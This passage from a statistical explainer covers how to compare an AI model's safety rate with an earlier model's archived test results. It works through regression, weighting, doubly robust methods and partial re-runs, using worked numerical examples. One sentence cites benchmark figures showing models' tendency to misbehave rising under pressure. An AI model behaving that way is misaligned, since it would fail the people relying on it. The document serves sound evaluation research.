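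In the example, the predictions of 99% and 90% have a standard deviation of 4.5 points across the current prompts, so the first part contributes a standard error of 4.5/√2,000, or 0.10 points. If the developer treats the half-and-half mix as a fixed target, this part drops out. The second part is then

√(0.5² × 0.99 × 0.01 / 6,400 + 0.5² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 1,600) = 0.38 points

The same calculation for the new model, with its own rates and 1,000 prompts of each kind, gives a standard error of 0.43 points. The standard error of the difference is √(0.38² + 0.43²), or about 0.58, so the estimated difference of +1.5 points has a 95% interval of about 0.4 to 2.6. Treating the mix as random barely changes this interval, because a larger share of adversarial prompts would lower both models' rates.

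*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards agency NIST, makes a related distinction between accuracy on a fixed set of questions and accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The second has wider intervals, and two models can differ significantly on the first but not on the second. The interval above is between these two cases because it fixes the shares of ordinary and adversarial prompts but treats the prompts of each kind as a sample.

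An archive ten times as large would cut the earlier model's standard error from 0.38 to 0.12 points, but the standard error of the difference would fall only to 0.45, because the new model would still have answered only 2,000 prompts. Doubling the number of ordinary prompts in the archive would have almost no effect, because the 1,600 adversarial prompts account for about 97% of the earlier model's variance, although they are only a fifth of the archive.

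### Prompts that share a template

These calculations treat every prompt as independent, but often they aren't, because testers write a template and fill in different details, or translate one request into several languages. Bonás and colleagues ran 6,480 trials on each model, but all came from 108 scenarios. If a model fails on one version of a scenario, it will probably fail on others, so the extra versions add less information than the same number of independent prompts would.

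Grouping can have a large effect on the standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recalculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on existing tests. Accounting for grouping raised the standard error from 0.86 to 1.62 points on a test that poses the same mathematics problems in many languages, and tripled it on a reading test with many questions about each passage. For groups of equal size n, the variance is multiplied by the design effect, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where ρ is the correlation between grades in the same group. *GYROval* (2026) applies this formula from survey sampling to language models.

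Suppose the 1,600 adversarial prompts in the archive came from 80 templates with 20 versions each, and ρ is 0.2. The design effect is then 4.8, and the earlier model's standard error rises from 0.38 to 0.82 points. Even if the current prompts are all independent, the interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to +3.3, so the developer could no longer rule out that the new model is slightly less safe.

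With many features and related prompts, the bootstrap is often easier than a formula. The analyst resamples the historical prompts with replacement, keeping the original sample size, does the same for the current prompts, then refits the regression and recalculates the difference. After a few thousand repetitions, the spread of the differences estimates the standard error. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average but makes an exception for complicated estimators, which would include this one. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, resamples whole groups instead of single items. An analyst should do the same here with templates, drawing or omitting all of a template's prompts together, even if they appear in both sets.

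No method does well with very few groups. *GYROval* cites a minimum of roughly 50 groups for standard errors that account for grouping. With fewer, these errors tend to be too small. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns more generally against the usual normal-theory intervals for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

### Few recorded failures

The number of failures limits how complex the regression can be more than the number of prompts does. Zhang and colleagues kept their regressions simple for an HIV trial because their external control group had 404 patients but only about 36 treatment failures. A safety archive with 8,000 prompts and a 99.9% safety rate would contain eight failures, too few to estimate the effects of language, category and attack type separately.

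The earlier model may have no recorded failures on prompts with a particular feature. Suppose the archive includes 50 Hindi prompts, all of which the model answered safely. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a logistic regression, then pushes the Hindi coefficient towards infinity and predicts 100% safety in Hindi. Statisticians call this separation. A model with a true safety rate of about 94% would still answer all 50 prompts safely one time in 20, so the archive doesn't rule out a rate well below 100%. The bootstrap doesn't reveal this uncertainty, because every resample of the Hindi answers contains only safe ones.

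A common remedy is Firth's correction, a penalty that keeps the coefficients finite. In the simplest case, it is equivalent to adding half a safe answer and half an unsafe one to the 50, which gives a prediction of 99.0%. *Assessing covariate-adjusted risk differences in small-sample clinical trials* (2026) explains that the penalty pulls predictions towards 50%, so it predicts too many failures for a very safe model. *On the use of G-computation in small randomized controlled trials* (2026) adds that the penalty can make the average prediction differ from the observed rate in the data used to fit the model, whereas the two are equal in an ordinary logistic regression with an intercept.

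A modified version of Firth's method, called FLIC, shifts the intercept so that the average prediction again equals the observed rate. This helps in a trial, where the analyst fits the model and averages its predictions over the same patients. With an external control, however, the shift matches the average over historical prompts to the historical rate, while the analyst needs the average over current prompts. A developer with few recorded failures may do better to merge categories than to rely on a correction designed for another setting.

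### When the regression has the wrong shape

The same difference between fitting and averaging explains why a badly chosen curve causes more error here than in a randomised trial. Randomisation gives both groups the same mix of patients on average, so errors that cancel in one group also cancel in the other. This isn't guaranteed with an external control, because its mix may differ from the new group's.

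Suppose testers grade attacks from level 0 (none) to level 2 (sophisticated), and conditional mean exchangeability holds exactly. The earlier model's safety rate drops a little from level 0 to level 1 and sharply at level 2. An analyst fits a straight line to a very large archive and gets a predicted safety rate of 100% at level 0, falling by 7 percentage points per level.

| Attack level | Share of historical prompts | Share of current prompts | True safety | Straight line | Error in points |
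|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 20% | 99% | 100% | +1 |
| 1 | 30% | 30% | 97% | 93% | −4 |
| 2 | 10% | 50% | 80% | 86% | +6 |
| Average over historical mix | | | 96.5% | 96.5% | 0 |
| Average over current mix | | | 88.9% | 90.9% | +2.0 |

The line is right on average for the historical prompts because its errors cancel. The current set has five times the share of level-2 prompts, where the line overestimates safety the most, so the errors no longer cancel and the analyst overestimates the earlier model's safety by 2.0 points. A new model that was 1.5 points safer would appear 0.5 points less safe.

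More history of the same kind would not help, because the line is already the best straight line for that mix. Bertolini and colleagues say that, in general, the regression's error must be negligible compared with the trial's sampling error, and they concede that this can be difficult to achieve. Here, with 2,000 current prompts and a safety rate of about 90%, the sampling error is about 0.7 percentage points, a third of the regression's error.

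A logistic curve bends in the right direction and would predict about 89.4%, half a percentage point too high. Giving each level its own coefficient would remove the error. That is easy with three levels and plenty of data, but harder with a finer scale. *PropensityBench* (2025) reports how much of a model's total tendency to misbehave had appeared by each of 13 levels of pressure. For OpenAI's o3, the share was 20% at level 0, 55% by level 1 and 66% by level 2, so the first step added about three times as much as the second. Some relationships also reverse direction. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed et al., 2026) models success as most likely when a tendency is neither too weak nor too strong, which a curve that only rises or only falls cannot fit. That work concerns tendencies of models rather than features of prompts, but a regression on prompt features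 could fail in the same way.

An analyst can look for such errors in the archive by comparing predicted and recorded safety at each level. Comparing overall averages would not reveal them, since those match exactly in the example. If the archive has 800 prompts at level 2, the recorded rate of about 80% has a standard error of 1.4 points, so the line's prediction of 86% is clearly wrong. With only 40, the standard error is over six points and the analyst could easily miss the error, even though half of the current set is at that level. The analyst can also give level-2 prompts more weight when fitting the line, as in weighted regression.

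## Weighting earlier prompts to match the new ones

In the three-level example, an analyst can give more weight to each archived level-2 prompt, so that the archive has the same mix of levels as the current set. This is an alternative to searching for a better curve.

### Odds weights

The weights come from the propensity score, which is the probability that a prompt with given features belongs to the current set:

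p(X) = P(Z = 1 | X)

To estimate it, the analyst puts both sets of prompts into one list and fits a logistic regression that predicts which set each prompt came from. Each historical prompt then gets a weight equal to its odds of being current, p(X) / [1 − p(X)]. Bayes' rule shows why this works. If there are n₁ current and n₀ historical prompts, and prompts of kind x have shares p₁(x) and p₀(x) in the two sets, then

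p(x) / [1 − p(x)] = n₁p₁(x) / [n₀p₀(x)]

Prompts of kind x make up a share p₀(x) of the historical set. Multiplying this share by the weight cancels p₀(x) and leaves p₁(x), their share of the current set, times n₁/n₀. That factor is the same for every prompt, so it cancels when the analyst divides by the total weight.

In the main example, the odds are 1,000/6,400 for an ordinary prompt and 1,000/1,600 for an adversarial one. Rescaling them to average 1 across the archive gives weights of 0.625 and 2.5. With these weights, the 6,400 ordinary prompts count as 4,000, and so do the 1,600 adversarial ones. The weighted safety rate is 94.5%, the same as in the regression.

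Fitting a propensity score requires no grades, so a developer can finalize the weights before anyone grades the new model. The developer can check them by comparing the weighted archive with the current set, feature by feature. If testers drew both sets from one pool and deliberately took more adversarial prompts the second time, they can calculate the weights from their sampling rules instead of estimating them.

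### The cost in precision

Unequal weights make an average less precise, because it depends mostly on the heavily weighted prompts. The effective sample size is the number of equally weighted prompts that would give the same precision:

(Σw)² / Σw² = 8,000² / (6,400 × 0.625² + 1,600 × 2.5²) = 5,120

Matching the current mix therefore loses as much precision as discarding 2,880 prompts. The actual loss is larger because the formula assumes that all grades are equally variable, while the adversarial prompts have both the largest weights and the most variable grades. A rate of 94.5% from 5,120 prompts would have a standard error of 0.32 points, but the earlier calculation gave 0.38.

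The loss can be much larger with more features. In *Doubly robust augmented weighting estimators*, Campbell and Remiro-Azócar (2025) weighted synthetic data on 500 lung cancer patients to resemble another trial's patients in age, sex, physical condition and smoking. The effective sample size fell to about 155.

### Prompts with no counterpart in the archive

Weighting, like regression, requires the archive to include every kind of prompt in the current set. Suppose that 10% of current prompts are long conversations and the archive has none. The weighted average then describes only the other 90%, and readers can't tell this from the result. If the earlier model's rate on that 90% is 94.5%, its rate on the whole set could be anywhere from about 85% to 95%, depending on its rate on long conversations.

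Campbell and Remiro-Azócar warn that when a regression extrapolates to such prompts, its errors are almost impossible to diagnose, and the reported variance usually doesn't reflect them. Leaving the long conversations out is safer, but it changes which prompts the comparison covers, so the new model's rate must leave them out too.

Having only a few counterparts is not much better than having none. If the archive had eight long conversations among its 8,000 prompts, each would need a weight of 100. The effective sample size would be about 740, and changing the grade on one of those eight would move the earlier model's rate by 1.25 points, slightly more than the gap in the opening example. Adding more old results would help if long conversations were rare in the archive by chance, but not if the old test's rules excluded them.

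Recording more features makes conditional mean exchangeability more plausible but overlap less plausible, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues point out in *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (2017). For example, the earlier and current prompt sets may both contain Hindi prompts and cyberattack prompts, while only the current set has cyberattack prompts in Hindi. Many methods need strict overlap, meaning that the propensity score stays at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1, so that no weight becomes extreme. D'Amour and colleagues prove that strict overlap limits how far the two groups can differ in their average features, and that the limit tightens as the number of features grows. With very many features, strict overlap requires the groups' means to be nearly balanced on average across the features, according to the textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference*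 (2023).

Text embeddings make weighting hard because they may represent each prompt with hundreds of numbers. A classifier trained on them may separate old prompts from new ones almost perfectly, perhaps from the wording of a new template. Nearly every old prompt would then have a propensity score close to 0, and the few exceptions would receive most of the total weight. *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation* (2020) reports that classifier-based weights are often severely inaccurate when two datasets are far apart. This happened even in a one-dimensional example where the classifier had the right form. In that example, an exponential increase in data reduced the error only linearly.

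Near-perfect separation is a warning, but a comparison may still be possible, because the wording that identifies a prompt's set may have nothing to do with safety. An analyst can weight on fewer features, chosen because they predict the earlier model's failures. *Reliable LLM-as-a-judge Evaluation via Transferable Calibration* takes a similar approach to AI systems that grade text. Its method weights examples on a structured summary of what explains the grader's errors, rather than on the full text, and its intervals came closer to their stated coverage than those of the alternatives. Weighting on fewer features requires a stronger assumption, because any omitted feature that affects safety becomes part of the residual difference R.

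### Weighted regression

An analyst can also combine weights with an outcome regression. Zhang and colleagues adapted this method, weighted regression, to hybrid trials. Without a re-run control, the steps are:

1. Estimate p(X) from the features of both sets of prompts.
2. Weight each historical prompt by p(X) / [1 − p(X)].
3. Fit the outcome regression to the weighted historical grades.
4. Average its predictions over the current prompts, as in G-computation.

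In the three-level example, dividing each level's current share by its historical share gives weights of 1/3, 1 and 5.

| Attack level | Weight | True safety | Weighted straight line | Weighted logistic curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 99% | 102.7% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 1 | 97% | 92.1% | 96.4% |
| 2 | 5 | 80% | 81.5% | 80.2% |
| Average over current mix | | 88.9% | 88.9% | 88.9% |

The weighted line still predicts the wrong rate at every level, and an impossible one at level 0. But its errors now cancel out over the current mix of prompts instead of the historical mix, so its average is right. The logistic curve gives the same average without predicting impossible rates.

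Weighting reduces the effective size of an 8,000-prompt archive to about 2,790. The standard error of the earlier model's rate rises from just under 0.6 points with the unweighted regression line to about 0.7 with the weighted one, which is a small increase compared with the 2.0-point bias that weighting removes. The regression isn't necessary here, because a simple weighted average of the recorded grades is also 88.9%. It becomes useful when the weights are only roughly right, because it can adjust for the remaining differences between the earlier and new prompts.

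Partial weighting is a compromise. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) discusses raising the weights to a power λ, where smaller values move every weight towards 1 and reduce the variance. Taking the square roots of the weights here (λ = ½) brings the effective sample size back up to about 6,060, and the weighted line gives 89.5%, an error of 0.6 points instead of 2.0.

### Why one correct model is enough

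Weighted regression is doubly robust. If conditional mean exchangeability holds, its large-sample bias is zero when either the propensity model or the outcome regression is correct. The proof relies on two properties of the regression: it has an intercept, and it uses the canonical link. A link is the transformation that connects the predicted rate to the sum of the features' effects, and the canonical one for yes-or-no outcomes is the log-odds of logistic regression. With both properties, maximum likelihood makes the weighted errors sum to zero over the historical prompts:

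Σ wᵢ [Yᵢ − m̃(Xᵢ)] = 0

where m̃ is the fitted regression.

Suppose first that the propensity model is correct but the regression may have the wrong shape. Let w(X) be the odds and c the ratio P(Z = 1)/P(Z = 0). For any function g of the features, correct weights turn an average over historical prompts into one over current prompts:

E[w(X) g(X) | Z = 0] = c E[g(X) | Z = 1]

As the archive grows, the fitted regression settles on some curve m*(X), and the sum above becomes

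E[w(X) {Y − m*(X)} | Z = 0] = 0

Among historical prompts with the same features, Y averages m₀(X), so m₀(X) can replace Y. Taking g to be m₀ − m* then gives

c E[m₀(X) − m*(X) | Z = 1] = 0

The average of m* over current prompts therefore equals the average of m₀, which is θ₀ by conditional mean exchangeability. This holds even if the curve is wrong everywhere, like the line in the table.

Now suppose the regression has the right form but the weights are wrong. Among prompts with the same features, the errors Y − m₀(X) average zero, and they still do when multiplied by any positive weight that depends only on those features. The true coefficients therefore still solve the weighted equations, so the fitted regression approaches m₀ and its average over current prompts approaches θ₀.

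With a non-canonical link, maximum likelihood multiplies each error by a further factor that varies with the features, so the weighted errors need not sum to zero. Campbell and Remiro-Azócar simulated a case where the propensity model was correct but the outcome model was wrong. In samples of 1,000, weighted regression had a bias in the log odds ratio of about 0.02 with a logistic link and 0.16 with the Cauchit, a non-canonical link.

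Penalties such as Firth's correction also move the weighted average prediction away from the weighted safety rate. The analyst can make the two equal again by shifting the intercept, as in FLIC, although this shift was unhelpful for an unweighted external control.

### Augmented weighting and entropy balancing

Augmented weighting achieves double robustness without requiring a particular link. The analyst fits the outcome regression without weights, then uses the weights to estimate and remove its error:

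θ̂₀ = (1/n₁) Σ m̂₀(Xᵢ) + Σ vⱼ [Yⱼ − m̂₀(Xⱼ)]

The first sum, over current prompts, is the G-computation estimate. The second is over historical prompts, with weights vⱼ that add up to 1. In the three-level example, the original line gives an estimate of 90.9%. True safety differs from the line by −1, +4 and −6 points at the three levels. These differences average −2.0 points over the current mix, so the corrected estimate is 88.9%.

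The regression can be any prediction method, including a machine-learning model. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) derives a language model's expected loss on a new population from the same two terms, a regression averaged over the target and a weighted correction from the source. Because the estimate is a sum, it can exceed 100% for very safe models, a drawback that a weighted logistic regression avoids.

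Campbell and Remiro-Azócar designed their version for comparisons with no re-run control, and they take the weights from entropy balancing. The analyst looks for positive weights that give the historical prompts exactly the same averages as the current ones on chosen features. Usually many sets of weights would do, so the analyst takes the most even set by minimising Σ vⱼ ln vⱼ. The solution has the form

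vⱼ ∝ exp(γ′Xⱼ)

which is also the form of the odds from a logistic propensity model. The difference is that the coefficients γ guarantee balance in the actual data, whereas even a correct propensity model balances the sets only approximately in a finite sample. In the simulations, entropy balancing was also the more precise way to obtain weights. If no positive weights can produce the balance, the calculation fails to converge, which at least alerts the analyst to poor overlap.

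Matching a feature's average doesn't always match its whole distribution. In the three-level example, suppose the analyst matches only the average attack level, which is 1.3 in the current set. The weighted archive then has 17.4%, 35.2% and 47.4% of its weight at levels 0, 1 and 2, instead of 20%, 30% and 50%, and a safety rate of 89.3% instead of 88.9%. Matching the average squared level as well corrects all three shares and removes the error. Without augmentation, entropy balancing gives the correct safety rate in large samples if either the log-odds that a prompt is from the current set or the safety rate itself is linear in the balanced features, but neither is linear in the attack level here.

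Augmenting these imperfect weights with the original straight line doesn't help, because both models are wrong. If p̂₁(x) is the share of kind x after weighting, the error of the augmented estimate in a large archive is

Σ [p̂₁(x) − p₁(x)] [m₀(x) − m̂₀(x)]

Each term multiplies an error in the weights by an error in the regression, so the sum is zero if either the weights or the regression is right for every kind of prompt. In this example, the sum is (−0.026 × −1) + (0.052 × 4) + (−0.026 × −6), or about 0.4 points. The error is often small if both are only slightly wrong, but it can be large if they are badly wrong.

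Entropy balancing requires the graded answer to every historical prompt, but only averages for the current set. An outside tester could therefore match its own archive to a company's published prompt mix without seeing the prompts. *Transportable inference using target population summary statistics under covariate shift* (2026) explains that the analyst can balance only the statistics included in the summary. If a company states that 40% of its prompts are in Hindi and 50% are adversarial, the tester doesn't know how many are both.

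When only summary figures survive from the earlier results, the analyst can weight the new model's answers to match the old mix of prompts, the same direction of weighting that Campbell and Remiro-Azócar use in their main analysis. This estimates the new model's advantage on the historical prompts, which was 0.6 points in the main example instead of 1.5.

They recommend calculating the margin of error with a bootstrap that re-estimates the weights in every resample. Most software treats estimated weights as known, which can make the interval too narrow or too wide.

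### Doubly robust estimates of human ratings

*Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* (Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2025) applies augmented weighting to AI evaluation. It estimates how people would rate an AI system's answers in a target population of conversations and raters, using ratings from a different source population in which some raters also dropped out. It doesn't compare an old model with a new one, but the mathematical problem is nearly the same, with the source ratings in place of the archive.

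Guerdan and colleagues' regression predicts a person's rating from the text, the person's demographic group, and a rating by a language model playing someone from that group (a "persona rating"). They represent the text by an embedding reduced to 15 numbers. A classifier that separates two sets well may still give poor probabilities, and turning those into weight ratios can enlarge the errors. They instead take the unusual approach of training a neural network to output the weight directly, by minimising the Riesz loss. For one kind of prompt with weight b and no dropout, the loss is p₀b² − 2p₁b, which is smallest at b = p₁/p₀, the normalised odds weight.

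They tested the method on three datasets:

- A fully synthetic one, with 2,500 source and 2,500 target samples and a known true answer.
- 1,000 real conversations from a collection called PRISM, where GPT-5 supplied the "human" ratings of helpfulness. The source conversations were on controversial topics, and the target conversations had no set topic.
- 300 conversations from DICES, a safety dataset, with 25 human ratings of harmfulness each. Experts had flagged one type of harm in the source conversations and several in the target ones.

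The researchers varied the covariate shift by mixing target conversations into the source sample and changing the raters' demographics. They also varied the dropout rate and the quality of the persona ratings, and ran 40 trials per setting. The table shows how often, across all these conditions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true average.

| Method | Synthetic | PRISM | DICES |
|---|---|---|---|
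| Plain average of source ratings | 6% | 0% | 0% |
| Regression only | 44% | 2% | 4% |
| Weighting only | 0% | 0% | 7% |
| Doubly robust, weights from separate probability models | 85% | 82% | 32% |
| Doubly robust, weights estimated directly | 100% | 93% | 86% |

The direct method kept its coverage when covariate shift was moderate, but not at every level of shift. Guerdan and colleagues measured shift by the Sinkhorn distance, which is roughly the effort needed to move one set of embedded samples onto the other. That distance depends on the embedding and the data, so a developer can't use their "moderate" range as a cut-off for a different prompt set. On PRISM and DICES, valid coverage also required persona ratings that correlated with human ratings at about 0.65 or more. GPT-5's own persona ratings on DICES correlated at 0.43.

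The last two rows are the most informative for anyone who plans to weight text. Both methods are doubly robust, but on DICES one had 32% coverage and the other 86%. The main difference between them was how they estimated the weights. Double robustness guarantees apply to large samples and correct models, so they don't ensure that an analyst can estimate good weights from a few hundred conversations.

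### Errors that remain

If both models are wrong, a larger sample can make the result more misleading. When Campbell and Remiro-Azócar simulated this case with 1,000 patients, the 95% intervals from every doubly robust method contained the truth at most about 40% of the time. With 200 patients, they contained it at least 75% of the time because they were wider.

Poor overlap can cause bias even when every kind of prompt has some counterpart. *Transporting treatment effects by calibrating large-scale observational outcomes* (2026) simulated two datasets with a single feature and gradually increased the difference between them. The augmented weighting estimators performed about as well as outcome regression while the datasets were similar. At the largest differences, they were noticeably biased, although the overlap assumption still formally held.

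Neither model can correct a residual difference. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an example from models that make predictions about users. Weighting on user attributes can reproduce a change in the mix of users, but not a change in how active otherwise similar users are. In the main example, G-computation, weighting and weighted regression all give 94.5% instead of the true 95.0%. A larger archive would only make the three estimates converge more closely on 94.5%.

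*Leveraging External Controls in Clinical Trials* (Liu, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) describes mean exchangeability as often implausible in practice and shows that analysts can test it only with a re-run control.

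## Re-running the earlier model on some of the new prompts

When a full re-run is too expensive, testers can run the earlier model on a random subset of the current prompts. The subset needs to be random because if testers chose prompts that are quick to grade, for example, the results would only apply to prompts of that kind.

In the main example, suppose the testers randomly choose 200 ordinary and 200 adversarial prompts. The earlier model answers 390 of the 400 safely, or 97.5%. That is well above the 94.5% predicted from the archive, and above the 95.0% assumed earlier. The new model had already answered 384 of the same prompts safely, or 96.0%. It is therefore 1.5 points behind the earlier model in the re-run, although the adjusted comparison with the archive had put it 1.5 points ahead.

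### Pairing the answers

Both models answered the same 400 prompts, so an analyst can match their grades.

| | Earlier model safe | Earlier model unsafe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model safe | 380 | 4 | 384 |
| New model unsafe | 10 | 6 | 16 |
| Total | 390 | 10 | 400 |

The difference comes entirely from the 14 prompts on which the grades disagree: (4 − 10)/400 = −1.5 points. To find its standard error, score each prompt +1 if only the new model was safe, −1 if only the earlier one was, and 0 otherwise. The standard error is the standard deviation of these scores divided by √n, as *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) sets out:

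√[(14/400 − 0.015²) / 400] = 0.93 points

Two independent samples of 400 with the same safety rates would give a standard error of about 1.25 points. Pairing helps because prompts that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. The variance of a difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B)

and the last term is zero for independent samples. Here the correlation between the two models' grades is 0.46. Without pairing, the testers would need about 720 prompts per model for the same precision.

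The 95% interval for the difference runs from −3.3 to +0.3 points. McNemar's exact test and the continuity-corrected version in *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) both give a p-value of 0.18. The re-run therefore doesn't prove that the new model is less safe, but it is hard to reconcile with a 1.5-point improvement, which is more than three standard errors from the observed difference. The testers would need to re-run about 1,200 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a true deficit of 1.5 points.

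Some of the 14 disagreements may be due to chance, because a model can answer the same prompt safely once and unsafely the next time. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) separates this prediction noise from data noise, which comes from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers to each question reduces only prediction noise. On a coding test with 164 questions, two typical models that each solve about half must differ by 11 points for an unpaired comparison to show a significant difference. Comparing the models question by question reduces this to 8 points, and also averaging several answers reduces it to between 2 and 4. Wang's data all come from tests of correctness, so the gain may be different for safety. Someone also has to grade every extra answer.

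A precaution that takes fewer resources is to have the earlier model answer the 400 prompts twice and count the prompts on which its two grades differ. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a null test of this kind, which compares two samples from one model. If the count is close to 14, most of the disagreements between the two models could be due to chance.

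### Checking the archive

The re-run also gives the first estimate of the residual difference R, which is 97.5 − 94.5 = +3.0 points. The earlier model failed on 10 of the 400 prompts, compared with about 22 predicted from the archive. Allowing for sampling error in both the archive and the re-run, a gap this large would arise by chance about 1% of the time. Something other than the recorded mix of prompts has probably changed, but the re-run doesn't show what.

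Suppose the earlier model was safe on 198 of the 200 ordinary prompts (99%) and 192 of the 200 adversarial ones (96%). Its rates in the archive were 99% and 90%, so the whole discrepancy is in the adversarial prompts. But two failures in 200 are compatible with any safety rate from about 96.4% to 99.9%, so the match on ordinary prompts doesn't establish that the archive is still a good control for them.

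A re-run of this size can also miss a bias that matters. If R were 1.5 points, as large as the improvement the developer hoped to establish, a test at the usual 5% level would detect it only about a quarter of the time. So a developer can't treat a non-significant gap as proof that the archive is safe to use.

### Augmentation

The archive can still be useful for correcting the luck of the draw. A random subset may contain slightly too many hard prompts, and an outcome regression predicts which prompts are hard. Zhang and colleagues call this correction augmentation:

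θ̂₀ = Ȳ_R − m̄_R + m̄_all

Here Ȳ_R is the earlier model's safety rate on the re-run prompts, m̄_R is its mean predicted rate on those prompts, and m̄_all is its mean predicted rate on all current prompts.

In the main example, both means are 94.5% because the testers drew the same number of prompts from each category, so the estimate stays at 97.5%. If they had ignored categories, they might have drawn 180 ordinary prompts and 220 adversarial ones. The mean prediction for that draw would be 94.05%, so the analyst would add 0.45 points to the re-run rate.

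A wrong regression causes no large-sample bias, because it enters twice with opposite signs. As the data grow, the fitted regression settles on some function m*, right or wrong. Random selection ensures that m* has the same average, θ*, over the re-run prompts as over all current prompts. The estimate therefore approaches

θ₀ − θ* + θ* = θ₀

G-computation keeps only the last term of the augmentation formula, so nothing cancels its error.

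AI evaluation uses the same formula under the name prediction-powered inference, which *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (Song, Kluger and colleagues, 2026) explains in detail. Typically, an AI grader scores every answer, and people grade a small sample to correct its errors. In the basic method, the sample must be random, and the predictions must come from a model trained on other data. Training on the graded sample as well ("double-dipping") makes the prediction errors look too small and the confidence intervals too narrow. Fitting the prediction model only to the archive avoids this problem.

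An unbiased adjustment can still make an estimate less precise. Suppose the earlier model's true rates on current prompts are the 99% and 96% seen in the re-run. In the uneven draw above, the 20 extra adversarial prompts lower the expected re-run rate by only 0.15 points. The analyst adds 0.45 points because the gap between categories is nine points in the archive, not three, so the estimate is 0.3 points too high. A draw with 20 too few adversarial prompts would make it 0.3 points too low. These errors average out over many draws, but they make each estimate less reliable.

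Fitting the regression to the re-run answers alone would give a gap of about three points and roughly the right correction, so the archive adds little once there are enough re-run data. Zhang and colleagues show that, in large samples, the variance depends on the curve the regression converges to, not on how precisely the analyst estimates it. If the regression has the right form and conditional mean exchangeability holds, the re-run answers alone lead to the same curve as the archive. They conclude that augmentation uses external data "in a superficial way". An archive is more useful when the re-run is too small to fit the regression, as it would be here, with only ten failures for estimating the larger model's 19 coefficients.

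The re-run therefore protects against bias but gives a less precise estimate. Its standard error for the earlier model's rate is about 0.78 points, and augmentation can barely reduce that. G-computation from the archive had a standard error of 0.38 points, but its estimate was three points away from the re-run result.

### Control variates

Augmentation is an example of a control variate, a quantity with a known average that an analyst uses to cancel some of the random error in an estimate. The general form has an adjustable coefficient λ:

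θ̂₀(λ) = Ȳ_R − λ(m̄_R − m̄_all)

Setting λ = 0 gives the plain re-run rate, and λ = 1 gives augmentation. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) explains how the variance depends on λ. The variance is lowest at λ*, which is the covariance between the estimate and the control divided by the control's variance. There, it is 1 − ρ² times the variance at λ = 0, where ρ is the correlation between the estimate and the control. The correction increases the variance if λ has the opposite sign to λ* or is more than twice its size.

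If the testers ignore categories when drawing prompts, λ* in the example is one third, because the true gap is three points and the predicted gap is nine. Full augmentation (λ = 1) is outside the useful range and raises the variance by about 3%. Even λ* lowers the variance by only 1%.

A perfect archive wouldn't help much more. If the earlier model's current rates were exactly 99% and 90%, ρ would be about 0.20 and the saving would be 4%. The predictions would differ by only nine points between categories, while each grade is either 0 or 100%. When failures are rare, knowing a prompt's category removes little of the uncertainty about its grade.

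The new model's grades are a better control, because it has answered all 2,000 prompts and its grades have a correlation of 0.46 with the earlier model's. The paired comparison ignores 1,600 of those answers. Including them requires a small change to the formula, because the factor 1 − ρ² assumes that the analyst knows the control's average exactly. *Sim2Val* (2025), which supplements a few expensive tests with many cheap ones, estimates the average from the extra tests, so the gain also depends on how many there are. With n re-run prompts and k others, the factor is

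1 − ρ² × k/(n + k) = 1 − 0.21 × 0.8 = 0.83

The estimated difference is still −1.5 points, because the new model's rate is 96.0% on both the 400 prompts and the full set. The standard error of the difference falls from 0.93 to about 0.75, so the 95% interval just excludes zero. But the earlier model failed only ten times, which makes the normal approximation too rough for this to be strong evidence of a difference.

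The control's average must come from the current prompts. In *HERO*, Ruan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead use the averages of prompt features from past evaluations, assuming that those features have a similar distribution in both periods. In two evaluations of AI systems that generate 3D objects, one of them about safety, this reduced the standard deviation of their estimates by about 5–10%. Their method would cause bias in the main example, where the adversarial share rose from 20% to 50%. Adjusting the re-run to the historical 20% share would raise the earlier model's rate from 97.5% to 98.4%, its rate on the old mix of prompts.

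An archive of evaluation results can also help testers decide which prompts to re-run. *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees* (Wu, Nair and Candès, 2026) uses earlier models' results on a fixed set of questions to predict where a new model will succeed. It then selects questions one at a time and uses the answers to correct the predictions. Its confidence intervals were as narrow as those from random sampling with up to five times as many questions, and in large samples they are valid even if the prediction model is wrong. A developer could instead use newer models' grades on the current prompts to choose where to re-run the earlier model.

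They show that the chance of selecting a question should ideally be proportional to √[p(1 − p)], where p is the probability of success. With the archive's rates of 99% and 90%, the analyst would re-run about three adversarial prompts for each ordinary one. If those rates were right, re-running 300 adversarial and 100 ordinary prompts would reduce the standard error of the earlier model's rate from 1.12 to 1.00 percentage points. With the rates found in the re-run, it would fall from 0.78 to 0.75. As long as the analyst weights the two categories equally afterwards, errors in the archive can affect only the precision of the estimate.

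### Prognostic adjustment

Clinical researchers have a similar method called prognostic covariate adjustment, or PROCOVA, which Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, describe:

1. Train a model on historical control patients to predict the outcome without the new treatment.
2. Use it to give every patient in the new trial a predicted outcome, called a prognostic score.
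3. Fit a regression to the trial data that includes the treatment, the score and usually other patient characteristics.
4. Take the treatment's coefficient as the estimated effect.

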